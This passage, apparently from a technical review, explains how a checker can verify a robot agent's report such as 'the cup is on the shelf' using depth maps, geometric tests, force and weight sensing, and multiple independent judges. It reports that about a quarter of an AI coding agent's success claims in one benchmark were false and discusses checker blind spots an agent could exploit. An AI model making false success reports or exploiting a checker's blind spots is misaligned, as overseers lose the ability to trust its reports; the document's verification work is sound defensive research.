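The final uncertainty is useful for ranking pixels within an image, but it doesn't give the error in centimetres. When Cao and colleagues tried to calibrate it, the result varied across image collections and distances. They also found the method less effective where the sensor's readings are consistently wrong. Stacked glasses remain an unsolved problem because a single pixel can show several real surfaces at different distances.

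In tests on a real robot arm, the restored depth raised the grasp success rate from 54.4% to 76.7% in 20 cluttered scenes with many transparent and shiny objects. When Cao and colleagues also used the uncertainty to choose between grasps, the rate fell to 70.3%, though the drop could be due to chance. In one failure, the robot chose a part of the object where the depth was reliable but the grip was off-centre and unstable.

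Software built for raw depth can also perform worse on restored depth. Cao and colleagues tested a program that estimates the position and orientation of objects. With raw depth, its estimates closely matched the true 3D box at a rate of 17.2%. The rate fell to 11.4% when they switched only the test data to restored depth, but rose to 30.3% when they also trained the program on restored depth. A checker needs to be tested again after any such change, even if the new depth maps are more accurate.

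Besides filling holes, completion can add surfaces that the camera never saw. In *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection* (Almeida, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot picked up partly hidden objects. One network uses about 2,000 measured points to generate 8,192 more that represent the whole object, and a second network adds further detail. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 grasps, against 3 of 10 for a simpler system that also chose its grasps differently.

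At that stage, about four fifths of the points come from a model. The model's points are a sensible guess about the back of a bottle, and a robot needs that guess to plan a grasp. But if a checker uses the same point cloud to test whether the bottle touches the shelf, the points that appear to touch may come from the model.

### When images worked better than a depth camera

A depth sensor is not always better than a colour camera. In *GraspView*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared a RealSense D455 depth camera with their own system, also called GraspView, which uses only colour images. It estimates the shape of the scene with a learned model called VGGT. A vision-language model picks a promising second viewpoint, the arm moves its wrist camera there, and the system combines the two views. The table shows the percentage of successful grasps at three distances.

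| System | 30 cm | 50 cm | 70 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 10 | 40 | 85 |
| GraspView | 80 | 85 | 85 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the depth camera measuring poorly at close range. This is expected from the limit on disparity, since a stereo camera can't find the right match for an object that is too close. A checker with a depth camera on the robot's wrist could have the same problem, because the camera is closest to the object just when the gripper lets go.

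The comparison measured successful grasps, and a grasp can succeed despite some error in depth if the gripper opens wider than the object. The comparison therefore doesn't show that image-based depth is accurate enough to verify a report. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of trials or the error in the distances.

The extra viewpoint also explains some of GraspView's advantage. In a separate test with partly hidden objects, grasps using the depth camera succeeded 23% of the time from one view. Grasps using GraspView succeeded 33% of the time from one view and 75% when it could move the camera. The researchers didn't give the depth camera a second view, so the test can't show how much a second view would have helped it.

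Like MG-Grasp, GraspView gets its scale from the arm's joints, which show how far the camera moved. In one test, it had to shrink the estimated scene by 15%. After this correction, the camera's estimated position was still typically off by 11 cm. This error doesn't necessarily spoil a grasp, because the system plans grasps relative to the camera's current view. It would matter much more to a checker that compares the cup's position with a shelf's position on a stored map of the room.

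The two systems can also fail differently. At 30 cm, a depth camera may leave some pixels without a reading, which a checker can count, while VGGT gives every pixel a distance, including those it gets wrong. GraspView is good evidence against using a depth camera outside its working range, but it only weakly supports replacing the camera with a model to catch false reports.

### How a sensor can test itself

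A checker can test its sensor on a surface with a known position, such as the floor. If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat floor, the checker can fit a plane to the floor points and compare the plane's height and slope with the expected values. A one-degree error in the camera's recorded tilt makes the floor appear about 3.5 cm too high or too low at a distance of 2 m.

This test can also reveal that a stereo camera has gone out of alignment after a knock or a temperature change. With a focal length of 640 pixels, turning one lens sideways by 0.01 degrees shifts every disparity by about 0.1 pixel, as much as the matching error in the earlier example.

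The floor can't reveal every error in the camera's recorded position or orientation. If the recorded position is 10 cm too far left, or the camera has turned about a vertical axis, a flat floor still appears at the right height and slope. A shelf corner or printed marker at a known position can reveal these errors. A marker on the shelf also tests the sensor at the distance that matters.

The robot's gripper can serve as a movable marker. The checker can calculate the gripper's position from the arm's joint angles and compare it with the gripper's position in the depth map. If the two differ, the fault could be in the arm, the camera or the calibration between them.

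Other tests use only the sensor's own data. A stereo program can match the left image to the right and the right to the left, then discard any pixel where the two results disagree. This removes many errors in the strips visible to only one lens, but a repeating pattern can produce the same wrong match in both directions. A time-of-flight camera can discard pixels where the signal is weak or where measurements at different modulation frequencies give different distances.

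Taking several readings of a still scene measures random noise, and averaging them reduces it. The average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the random error of a single reading. Averaging does not reduce a steady error, such as an extra 3 cm caused by light bouncing off a wall, so readings that agree closely can all be wrong.

A depth map of the empty shelf, recorded before the task, helps in judging later changes. If the empty shelf gave good readings and a cup-sized hole appears in the depth map after the robot's visit, something has probably changed there, though the hole doesn't show how far away the object is. An unchanged depth map doesn't prove that the shelf is still empty, because the sensor may be measuring the shelf through a drinking glass.

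For the same reason, a sensor that measures the floor perfectly may still measure a glass wrongly. The opaque-replacement method can test for this before the checker is used. Someone places the real glass on the shelf, records its position as measured by the sensor, and repeats the measurement with a painted copy in the same place. If the two positions differ by more than the task allows, the checker should return "undetermined" for that glass, even if its depth map looks clean.

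## How is a statement about the scene turned into a geometric test?

To test on(cup, shelf), a checker compares the measured positions of the cup, the board and the gripper. It also needs the size of the measurement errors to confirm or contradict the report.

### From a report to predicates

"The cup is on the shelf" translates directly into on(cup, shelf). "Done" doesn't name any objects, so the checker has to take its predicates from the instruction. *Text2Motion* (2023), a planning system for robot arms, similarly uses the instruction to predict, before the robot moves, which combination of on(a, b), under(a, b) and inhand(a) should hold at the end. A "satisfaction function" then converts the objects' positions into a list of the predicates that hold, and returns true if the goals are on the list. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same definitions.

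A list like this cannot record "undetermined", so a cup the robot failed to find looks the same as a cup on the floor.

Each predicate also needs a definition, and the everyday word is often too ambiguous to supply one. In *Hierarchical Planning for Long-Horizon Manipulation with Geometric and Symbolic Scene Graphs* (2020), a robot puts objects away in a kitchen and can have the goal On(Can, shelf A). The same system has a separate predicate, In, for objects inside a shelf, but either could reasonably describe a cup on the middle board of a bookcase.

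A definition can also leave out what its name describes. One of the simulated kitchens used by Athalye and colleagues has a predicate called KettleBoiling, which is true when the kettle is on a burner and the matching knob is turned on. An empty kettle would pass. This is harmless in a simulator without water, but in a real kitchen, a checker with the same definition would confirm a false report that an empty kettle was boiling.

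### From pixels to a gap

Once the checker has its predicate, it needs to find the two objects. An image model outlines the cup and the shelf in the colour image, and the checker looks up the depth Z of each pixel inside the outlines. If a pixel is x to the right of the image centre and y below it, the point it shows is at

$$X = \frac{xZ}{f}, \qquad Y = \frac{yZ}{f}$$

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a pixel 60 to the right of the image centre with a depth of 1.0 m corresponds to a point 10 cm to the right of the camera's axis. Repeating this calculation for every pixel gives one set of points for the cup and another for the shelf.

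A program can shrink an outline by, say, three pixels to remove the flying pixels along its edge. At one metre, each pixel covers 1.7 mm, so this cuts 5 mm off the bottom of the cup and makes it appear to hover. The program has to add the 5 mm back.

The checker then fits a flat plane to the top of the board. A common method, called RANSAC, picks three shelf points at random, draws the plane through them, and counts how many of the other points lie close to it. It repeats this many times and keeps the plane with the most support, so a few stray points from a book or a reflection don't tilt the result. If **n** is a direction of length 1 pointing straight up from the board, every point **p** on the plane satisfies **n** · **p** = d for some number d. The gap between the board and the base of the cup is then

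$$g = \mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{p}_{\text{base}} - d$$

Fitting a curve to the cup's whole bottom edge, or fitting a stored 3D model of the cup to all its points, locates the base more accurately than taking the lowest measured point. If 100 points lie along the bottom edge, each with a random height error of 4 mm, the lowest will typically be about 1 cm too low, and a cup held 1 cm above the shelf would appear to touch it.

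The cup's horizontal position is also easy to get wrong. A camera in front of the shelf measures only the near side of the cup, so the average of the measured points is closer to the camera than the cup's centre is. For a cup 8 cm wide, the difference is about 3 cm, so a cup safely near the front of the shelf could appear to be over the edge. Fitting a circle to the curved front gives the true centre.

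With these quantities, the test is

$$\text{on}(a,b):\quad \lvert g\rvert \le \tau, \qquad e \ge m, \qquad s \ge c$$

Here τ is the largest gap that still counts as contact, e is how far the centre of the cup is inside the edge of the board, and s is the smallest distance between the cup and the gripper. The person who sets up the checker chooses τ and the two margins, m and c.

The condition on the gripper is needed because a cup held 5 mm above the board is hard to distinguish from one resting on it by measuring the gap alone. If the gap is very small, the gripper is well clear, and nothing else is holding the cup, the cup must be resting on the board or on something thin lying on it.

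### How large the errors are

Bai and colleagues, for example, added realistic errors to the simulated sensors in *RUIBench*. Each depth reading has an error of 1 mm plus 0.3% of the distance. Each camera's recorded pose is wrong by 3 mm in position and 0.3 degrees in angle. At one metre, the angular error shifts a point sideways by 5.2 mm.

Errors with unrelated causes seldom all push in the same direction, so the usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root (known as adding in quadrature). Treating each figure as a standard deviation, the combined error at one metre is

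$$\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2 + 5.2^2} \approx 7.2\ \text{mm}$$

| Distance | Depth error | Camera position | Camera angle | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.5 mm | 3 mm | 2.6 mm | 4.7 mm |
| 1 m | 4 mm | 3 mm | 5.2 mm | 7.2 mm |
| 2 m | 7 mm | 3 mm | 10.5 mm | 12.9 mm |

The result at one metre is close to the 5 to 7 mm error that Bai and colleagues measured for their whole pipeline on labelled frames, although the objects in those frames may be at other distances.

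The combined figure slightly overstates the error in a test of height. An error in depth moves a measured point along the line of sight, while an error in angle moves it across that line. The cup's measured height therefore depends almost entirely on the depth reading if the camera looks straight down at the shelf, and almost entirely on the angle if it looks from the front.

If the checker takes the shelf's height from an accurate plan of the room and measures only the cup, its estimate of the gap between them has an error of about 7 mm. It can easily rule out contact if the gripper is holding the cup 20 cm above the shelf, but it can't distinguish contact from a 5 mm gap.

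The checker can get a more accurate result by measuring the cup and the board in the same image. If the camera's recorded position is 3 mm too high, both appear 3 mm too high, and the gap between them stays the same. An error in the recorded angle rotates both together, which doesn't change the gap either. The checker can therefore calculate g without knowing the camera's pose, but it still needs the pose to work out which shelf is in view and which way is up.

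The remaining error is in depth, about 4 mm per pixel at one metre. Part of it also cancels if the sensor overestimates the distance to the cup and the board by the same amount. Averaging over many pixels reduces the rest if the errors of neighbouring pixels are unrelated, but on a real sensor neighbouring pixels often share an error, so 4 mm is a sensible figure to plan with.

Taking more pictures from the same place doesn't help in this simulation, because the depth error is fixed for each viewpoint and the calibration error is fixed for the whole task. Moving the camera changes the depth error but not the calibration error. Averaging over four viewpoints would halve the depth error to 2 mm, but the combined error at one metre would fall only from 7.2 to 6.4 mm if the calibration error stayed the same.

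The real arm's two cameras disagreed by up to 1.5 cm, more than these simulated errors. One camera was across the table and the other was on the robot's wrist, and Bai and colleagues had calibrated both with a printed board on the table. If a checker took the cup's position from one camera and the shelf's from the other, a disagreement that large could hide a real gap or make a resting cup appear to hover. It is safer to measure the gap separately with each camera and compare the two measurements.

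### Choosing one of three answers

Let σ be the standard error of the measured gap. A simple rule allows two standard errors on either side:

- Confirm contact if $\lvert g\rvert + 2\sigma \le \tau$.
- Contradict it if $g - 2\sigma > \tau$.
- Otherwise, return "undetermined".

The tolerance has to suit the sensor's error. With a standard error of 7 mm, two standard errors are 14 mm, so a checker with a tolerance of 10 mm could never confirm contact. With a standard error of 4 mm and the same tolerance, the checker would confirm contact only when the measured gap was 2 mm or less. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this would happen for only 38% of cups that were touching the board.

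Raising the tolerance to 16 mm fixes that. The checker would then confirm contact for 95% of the cups that touch the board, and would contradict it if the measured gap was more than 24 mm. But it would also confirm contact for about 77% of cups held 5 mm above the board. No tolerance can reliably separate these two cases, because they produce nearly the same measurements, so the checker has to use the condition on the gripper to tell them apart.

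If the gap is large and negative, for example when the cup appears to be 3 cm inside the board, the calibration, the outlines or the depth readings must be wrong, because solid objects can't overlap. The checker should then return "undetermined" and report a fault.

The checker confirms on(cup, shelf) only if it confirms all three conditions. If each condition passes 95% of the time when it is true, and the errors are independent, the checker confirms 86% of true reports of this kind. The rate is lower for reports that combine several predicates, so a detailed report is harder to confirm than a vague one.

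Some systems replace the formula with a trained classifier. *Symbolic State Estimation with Predicates for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2022) describes "virtual predicate sensors", which estimate the probability that a predicate is true from the robot's observations. A checker could confirm a report when the probability is above 0.95, contradict it when it is below 0.05, and otherwise return "undetermined". This works only if the probabilities are accurate. During training, the method skips any predicate whose value the labelled state does not specify, but the finished classifier still gives a probability for every predicate, including those it has no good evidence about.

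*Points2Plans* (2024) also uses a learned model, which takes point clouds that show only one side of each object and works with relations such as Above(a, b) and Inside(a, b). A learned model may cope better with the missing far side than a simple formula does. But it has no stated tolerance, so it is hard to tell whether it would accept a 1 cm gap.

### Tests for inside, grasped and open

To test the predicate inside(a, b), the checker needs a model of the container that shows where its walls are. A simple test is whether the lowest point of the object is between the walls and below the rim. The test should not require the whole object to be below the rim, because a spoon in a mug sticks out of the top.

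Position error matters more when the container is small. If a mug is 7 cm wide on the inside and the position error is 7 mm, the end of the spoon has to be at least 1.4 cm from the wall before the checker can report "inside" with reasonable confidence. Only about a third of the mug's opening is that far from the wall. The mug also hides the end of the spoon from a camera at the side, so the checker needs a view from above or has to return "undetermined".

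An object that fits its container closely hides the opening as well as the part inside. *Symbolic State Estimation with Predicates* describes a peg as fully inserted when inside(peg, hole) is true and above(peg, surface) is false. A depth camera can measure only the part of the peg that sticks out. If 30 mm of a 50 mm peg is showing, at most 20 mm has gone in.

For grasped(a), the checker compares the object with the gripper:

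$$\text{grasped}(a):\quad \lvert w - w_a\rvert \le \tau_w, \qquad \lVert \Delta\mathbf{p}_a - \Delta\mathbf{p}_{\text{hand}}\rVert \le \tau$$

Here w is the measured distance between the fingers and $w_a$ is the width of the object where they hold it. The second condition requires the object to move as far as the hand, and in the same direction, when the robot lifts it without turning. A block that stays on the table fails this condition, even if the fingers have stopped at the right width.

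For open(d), the checker compares a drawer or door with its closed position:

$$\text{open}(\text{drawer}):\ \ell \ge \ell_{\min}, \qquad \text{open}(\text{door}):\ \theta \ge \theta_{\min}$$

The distance ℓ is how far the front of the drawer has moved out, and θ is the angle between the door and its frame. Depth sensors suit these tests because the surfaces are large and the movements are usually many times the error. An error of 4 mm at the edge of a door 30 cm wide changes the angle by only 0.8 degrees. Deciding what counts as open is harder, because a drawer that has moved 2 cm is not shut, but the gap is too small to take a plate out.

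*Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021) points out that a robot without such a test can fail to open a drawer and have no way to detect the failure. Its solution is a classifier that recognises states like "drawer is open" in colour images. Labelling every such state by hand would take too much work, so the method derives the labels from actions in videos of people. A clip of someone opening a drawer supplies a closed drawer at the start and an open one at the end. The method assumes that each action achieved its effect. If the training clips included a robot pulling at a jammed drawer, the method would label the closed drawer as open and train the classifier on that error.

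### Comparing predicted and measured depth

Instead of measuring gaps, a checker can work out what the depth sensor should measure if the report is true. It places a 3D model of the cup on a model of the shelf, calculates the depth map from the sensor's position, and compares this with the real depth map. For each pixel u, the difference is the residual:

$$r(u) = D_{\text{measured}}(u) - D_{\text{predicted}}(u)$$

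Suppose the cup should be 1.0 m from the sensor, in front of a wall at 1.3 m. If a pixel that should show the cup has a depth of 1.3 m, the residual is +30 cm. The sensor has measured the wall through the place where the cup should be, so the cup isn't there. If the pixel has a depth of 0.8 m, the residual is −20 cm. Something, perhaps the gripper, is blocking the sensor's view of that place, so the cup may or may not be there.

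| Residual | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | There is a surface where the cup should be |
| Clearly positive | The cup is missing from this pixel |
| Clearly negative | A nearer surface hides the place, so the pixel is not evidence either way |
| No reading | The pixel is not evidence either way |

"Clearly" means by more than two standard errors, which is about 8 mm at this distance with the depth errors from *RUIBench*. A negative residual is not evidence against the report, even though the picture doesn't match the prediction. If the checker treated it as evidence, it would contradict a true report whenever the arm got in the way.

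With a focal length of 600 pixels, a cup 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall covers about 2,900 pixels at one metre. If the gripper hides 1,200 of them and nearly all the remaining pixels match, the checker can reasonably confirm that a surface of the right shape is there. If nearly all the rest are positive instead, it can contradict the report. If the gripper hides the whole cup, the answer is "undetermined".

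The comparison has to allow for calibration error. An error of 0.3 degrees in the camera's angle shifts the cup's predicted position by about three pixels, which creates false residuals around its edge. The checker can ignore a narrow band along the edge.

A cup in the wrong place can block the sensor's view of its reported position. If the gripper is holding the cup 20 cm in front of the shelf, directly between the sensor and that position, every residual is negative. The rule for hidden pixels then gives "undetermined", even though the sensor has a clear view of the cup. To contradict the report, the checker must either rely on the image model to identify the nearer surface as the cup or use a sensor in another place.

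Not every matching pixel supports the report. A pixel that shows the wall beside the cup has the same predicted depth whether the cup is there or not. A better method predicts two depth maps, one with the cup and one without, and scores how much better the first one fits:

$$S = \sum_{u} \frac{r_{\text{without}}(u)^2 - r_{\text{with}}(u)^2}{2\sigma(u)^2}$$

The sum leaves out hidden pixels and pixels without a reading. A positive score favours the report. For the cup in front of the wall, each visible pixel contributes a great deal. For a coaster 3 mm thick, viewed from directly above, each pixel contributes only about 0.3. Thousands of these would add up to a large total, but it would be weak evidence if neighbouring pixels shared the same error.

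The statement on(cup, shelf) also doesn't specify where on the shelf the cup is. A checker that predicts one exact position would contradict a true report if the cup was 5 cm to the left of that position. It should try many positions along the board and test whether any of them fits the sensor data.

Mania and colleagues built most of what this method needs in 2021. The virtual camera in their copy of the room produces a colour image, a depth map and an outline of each object. They suggested that comparing depth could show whether a robot had unscrewed the lid of a milk carton, because an opening should appear where the lid was. But their experiments compared only colours. The system checked 822 object identifications, which were between 83% and 85% accurate before checking, and rejected many of the wrong ones. It couldn't detect that the robot had mistaken a carton of iced tea for another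 flavour. Depth wouldn't have helped, since the two cartons have the same shape.

They also proposed a test based on gravity. If the robot mistakes a milk carton pictured on a poster for a real one, the system places a virtual carton at that spot, where it either collides with the wall or falls. The same idea could test whether a cup is supported. The checker would release a virtual cup at the measured position. A drop of a few millimetres would be within the measurement error, but if the virtual cup fell to the floor, the real cup must be somewhere else or something must be holding it.

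The group later applied the method to a robot's finished work. *Towards Autonomous Verification* (Mania, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that handles kits for testing whether medical products are sterile. One of its jobs is to put a small red cap on a clear plastic canister. While the robot works, its virtual copy repeats the same movements with virtual objects. If the real gripper fails to pick up the cap, its touch sensors may be too noisy to reveal the failure, and the arm carries on as if it held the cap. The virtual robot still puts its cap on the canister. The system renders an image of that result and compares it with the real image, in which the canister has no cap.

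The cap fills so little of the image that comparing whole objects often missed it. Mania and colleagues therefore used what they knew about the canister's parts to crop both images to where the cap should be. They tested several comparison methods on 1,713 pictures of three operations, which also included attaching a yellow cap and removing a blue one from a needle. Cropping generally improved the results. The best method used the same recognition software to describe the cropped part in the real and rendered images, then compared the descriptions.

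This work compares colours and descriptions rather than depth, which is probably the right choice for coloured caps on clear plastic, because many depth sensors would measure the canister badly. A depth comparison would have an advantage for an opaque cup on a shelf, because it wouldn't depend on how realistic the rendered colours and lighting are. Both methods use the robot's commands to predict what should have happened, but take the answer from what the camera recorded.

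### Gripper, force and weight

Some facts are hard to establish with any camera. When Athalye and colleagues ran their system on a real robot, they had a model judge many predicates from images, but supplied Holding and HandEmpty directly because the hand often hid the object and no camera on the robot could consistently see the hand. *Long-Horizon Manipulation of Unknown Objects via Task and Motion Planning* (2021) defines its objects as point clouds but has a similar predicate for an empty hand, which it sets to true at the start of each plan.

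A checker can often do better by reading the distance between the fingers from sensors in the gripper. If the robot tries to grip a 6 cm block and its fingers meet, it isn't holding the block. If they stop 6 cm apart, it is holding something of the right width. The checker must use the measured distance rather than the gripper command, or it will repeat the mistake of the simulator check that passed a robot still holding a computer mouse.

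A force sensor in the wrist can show whether the cup is touching the shelf. A 300 g cup pulls on a stationary hand with a force of about 2.9 newtons. As the arm lowers the cup, the reading stays near 2.9 newtons until the cup touches the shelf, then falls as the shelf takes the weight. The force sensor can therefore distinguish contact from a 5 mm gap, which the depth sensor can't do. But it can't identify what is supporting the cup, which could be a book or the wrong shelf, so the depth map is still needed to show where the cup is.

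A scale under the shelf provides a similar check after the robot has let go. If the reading goes up by 300 g, something that weighs as much as the cup is now on the shelf. Weight can also test some claims that shape can't. A quarter of a litre of tea adds about 250 g, so a scale can distinguish a full cup from an empty one even if a lid hides the contents, though not tea from coffee. Small parts are harder to check because a plastic cap, for example, might weigh a gram or two, which a typical wrist sensor could easily miss.

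The checker can also have the robot move the object and measure the result. To test a grasp, the robot raises its hand by 10 cm. If the object also rises by 10 cm, the robot is holding it, and if the object stays where it was, the robot isn't. An error of 7 mm hardly matters when the movement is 10 cm, and a fixed error in height cancels because it affects the measurements before and after the lift equally.

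*Design of an Affordable Prosthetic Arm Equipped with Deep Learning Vision-Based Manipulation* (Imran, Escobar and Barez, 2021) describes two versions of this test for a simulated hand. One counts a grasp as successful if the object is above a set height at the end of the attempt. The other takes a picture after the attempt, has the hand try to drop the object, and takes a second picture. If the hand was empty, the two pictures should be identical. Real pictures always differ a little because of noise and changes in the light, so a real robot would need a threshold for how much difference to ignore. The second test also drops any object the hand is holding, so a correct report of a grasp is no longer true afterwards. This is acceptable when collecting training data but not when the robot is carrying someone's cup.

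A gentle push can test whether a cup is standing freely. If the robot pushes it 1 cm along the shelf and the cup moves 1 cm at the same height, the cup is resting on a surface and isn't stuck to the gripper. The push could also knock the cup over or off the edge, so it makes sense to measure first and push only if the measurement gives "undetermined".

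## When is a second measurement independent of the first?

Suppose a model checks the robot's own images, a program checks readings from a depth camera on the wall, and both checks indicate that a cup is on a shelf. The second result is valuable if the two checks make mistakes for unrelated reasons, but it adds nothing if they always make the same mistakes.

Statisticians call the first case conditional independence. Let T be the true state of the scene, and let A and B be the verdicts of the two checks. They are conditionally independent if

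$$P(A, B \mid T) = P(A \mid T)\,P(B \mid T)$$

Two checks are independent if, once we know where the cup really is, learning that one got it wrong doesn't change the odds that the other did too. We have to account for the cup's true location because two good checks agree most of the time by being right, so frequent agreement doesn't show that they share faults.

In *RUIBench*, about 26% of Claude Code's success claims were false. The fresh judge recognised 70.2% of the false claims and accepted 95.4% of the true ones. At these rates, 260 out of 1,000 claims would be false and 740 true. The judge would accept about 77 of the false claims and 706 of the true ones, so 9.9% of the accepted claims would still be false.

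Suppose we add a second judge with the same rates and accept a claim only if both judges accept it. If their errors are independent, about 23 false claims and 673 true ones are accepted, so 3.3% of the accepted claims are false. If the second judge errs on exactly the same claims as the first, that share stays at 9.9%.

The 26% covers all 30 tasks, but the judge's rates cover only 23. The example therefore shows the effect of independence rather than the accuracy of any real system.

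Most pairs of checks are somewhere between the two extremes. If each judge accepts a share a of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on those claims, both accept a share

$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)$$

The same formula works for true claims, with their own acceptance rate.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.3% |
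| 0.1 | 4.0% |
| 0.25 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 9.9% |

Adding a second, independent judge also means rejecting more true claims. One judge rejects about 34 of the 740 true claims, while two reject about 67 between them, because either one can veto a claim.

Adding more judges doesn't remove the errors they all make. Suppose that for 10% of the false claims, the gripper hides the cup in every image, and every judge that uses those images accepts the claim. However many of these judges vote, they accept at least 26 of the 260 false claims. Even if they also accept every true claim, at least 3.4% of the accepted claims are false, which is slightly worse than with two independent judges.

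Measuring whether two checks are independent requires claims whose truth is known. The useful figure is the share of false claims accepted by the first check that the second also accepts. For two independent judges with the fresh judge's error rates, it should be 29.8%. The fresh judge accepted only about 14 of Claude Code's 47 analysed false claims, so a second judge might accept four of those. Four out of 14 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 58%, which is too wide a range to show whether the judges are independent. The overall agreement rate wouldn't help, because two independent judges would agree on 83% of all claims anyway.

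### What separate checks tend to share

Because there are so few known errors to count, it is easier to look for causes of error that two checks share. A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or scene condition makes two supposedly separate measurements both wrong. The table lists the things that checks most often share, with an example of each.

| Shared by both checks | How both could go wrong together |
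|---|---|
| Image | The gripper hides an empty shelf in the only frame that both receive |
| Object detector | It outlines a bowl as the cup, and both checks then locate the bowl |
| Calibration | Someone moved the board used to calibrate both cameras, so both place the cup 2 cm too far from the edge |
| Clock | The log's timestamps are half a second off, so both checks use readings from just before the cup fell |
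| Lighting | Low sun puts glare on the colour image and washes out the depth camera's infrared pattern |
| Training data | Neither model has had many examples of clear plastic cups |
| Wording of the question | "On the shelf" also fits a cup balanced on a book, so both checks accept it |

A shared cause does the most harm when it pushes both checks towards the same wrong answer. Low sun does less harm if it makes the image model produce a false report but makes the depth camera return no reading, because the depth check can then return "undetermined" instead of confirming the false report.

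An engineer can test for these causes by creating them. Swap the cup for a bowl, shift one camera's recorded position by 2 cm, or delay its timestamps, and see whether one check stays right while the other goes wrong. This takes an afternoon instead of months of waiting for natural errors, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought of. (An agent that has learned to exploit its checker is a different problem, because it goes looking for the faults that nobody thought of.)

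### Depth from the robot's own picture

A depth map may not be independent evidence, because its distances can be estimated from the same picture that the agent used, and even by the same network layers.

In *GeoBridge-VLA*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model that works from colour images. Its vision encoder turns each image into numerical features. They froze the encoder and trained a decoder to predict depth from the encoder's intermediate features. They then froze the decoder too and fed its features back into the stream that controls the arm. On the robot, the system receives colour images, the state of the joints and an instruction, but no depth readings.

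For the simulated tasks, the decoder learned from the simulator's true depth. For the physical robot, it learned from depth maps that another model, Depth Anything 3, estimated from the robot's colour images. The physical robot's depth maps therefore involved no depth sensor, even in training.

The method seems to help the robot complete tasks. It succeeded in 148 of 200 physical trials, against 108 for SmolVLA, and in 70.9% of simulated episodes, against 60.0%. The finished model relies only slightly on its depth features, since switching them off lowered the simulation success rate by only about one point.

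The depth map is much less useful for checking a report. In simulated front views, its root-mean-square error was 13 cm, while testing whether a cup touches a shelf requires errors of no more than a few millimetres. A more accurate decoder wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that the action and the depth map rely on the same encoder. If the encoder produces the same features for a cup held in front of the shelf as for a cup standing on it, the decoder can't distinguish them, and both the action and the depth map will be wrong.

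The decoder could still serve as a probe and help explain a false report, but agreement between the depth map and the report would be weak evidence that the report is true.

*Beyond Which* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the models further by adding one pretrained model for depth and another for geometry to the VLA π0.5, as "two independent branches". Neither branch uses the VLA's own encoder, so an error in that encoder need not spread to them directly. But both process the same image, and the vision-language model inside the VLA steers both towards the relevant features with a summary of the task. If that model picks the wrong cube in a group, both branches may describe the wrong cube accurately.

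Neither system was built to check reports, and "independent" here describes the layout of a network. Adding either system's depth output to a checker would help much less than one might expect from an extra channel.

### A describer that doesn't know the task

Two checks that share an image can be made more independent by giving one of them less information about what the robot was supposed to do. For example, a model can be asked to describe the picture instead of being asked "Is the cup on the shelf?", because that question reveals which answer would count as success.

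Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *EVO-WAM* to filter training data. Their robot runs on a world action model, which generates a video of what should happen next and the arm movements to make it happen. They wanted to train the model on its own best attempts without running them on a robot. But some generated videos show the robot failing, and others show a success that the paired movements would not produce.

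The first filter is a vision-language model that works in two steps. It first receives the initial and generated images, without the instruction or the desired outcome, and describes the objects, their positions and whether the gripper is touching anything. It then receives the same images, the description and the instruction, and judges whether the goal holds, whether the gripper has let go where required, and whether the objects and the robot have kept their shape. If any of these answers is uncertain, the filter doesn't accept the video.

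The second filter checks the movements. A separate model, an inverse dynamics model, estimates from the video how the arm would have had to move. The program rejects the attempt if this estimate differs too much from the movements that the world action model generated. This filter rejected one attempt that the first had accepted. The video showed a stapler arriving on a scale, but when the researchers ran the generated movements in a simulator, the gripper moved towards the scale and left the stapler on the table.

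If the attempt passes, the vision-language model repeats its two steps twice, and at least two of the three judgements must be positive. Repeating the judgement reduces random variation, but all three judgements use the same model and images, so the majority can share a misreading.

Zhou and colleagues tested the filters on 700 generated attempts whose movements they had also run in a simulator. Of these, 208 succeeded and 492 failed.

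| Filter | Failures accepted | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 63 of 492 (12.8%) | 134 of 208 (64.4%) |
| Vision-language model and movement check | 15 of 492 (3.0%) | 92 of 208 (44.2%) |

The movement check removed about three quarters of the false acceptances and nearly a third of the correct ones. It clearly added information that the images alone did not provide, but it is harder to tell whether its errors were independent of the vision-language model's. It accepted 24% of the 63 failures that the model had wrongly accepted. If the errors were independent, it would also accept about 24% of the 429 failures that the model had rejected, but the published figures don't include its results on those.

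The experiments also don't compare a describer that knows the instruction with one that doesn't, so the benefit of withholding it is plausible but unmeasured. They use generated videos, not reports from a working robot. For a robot's report, the same arrangement would remove one shared cause, the wording of the question, with very little effort, but it wouldn't help with a cup hidden behind the gripper.

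### Working out which channel is wrong

If an image model finds the cup on the shelf and the wall camera measures an empty shelf, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone can't show which. Both could be wrong if the checks can err in different ways, for example if one puts the cup too far left and the other too far right.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, studied how far a pattern of disagreements can narrow down the possible faults. Their monitor compares the outputs of a self-driving car's sensors without examining the software behind each one. Each diagnostic test covers a set of possible faults and returns "pass" or "fail". The monitor then looks for the faults that best explain the full list of results, which they call a syndrome.

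A third channel makes it possible to identify which of two disagreeing channels is wrong. Suppose a scale under the shelf shows no added weight, which agrees with the wall camera and contradicts the image model. A single error by the image model would explain all three readings. Otherwise, the camera and the scale must both have failed in the same direction.

Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if its tests always identify the faults correctly when there are no more than κ of them. For tests that each compare two outputs, and that may pass when both outputs are wrong, one of their conditions is

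$$\kappa \le \frac{N-1}{2}$$

where N is the number of possible faults. With one possible fault per channel, two channels give κ = 0, so the tests can't guarantee the identification of even a single fault. Three channels can identify one fault, and five can identify two, provided there are enough comparisons between them.

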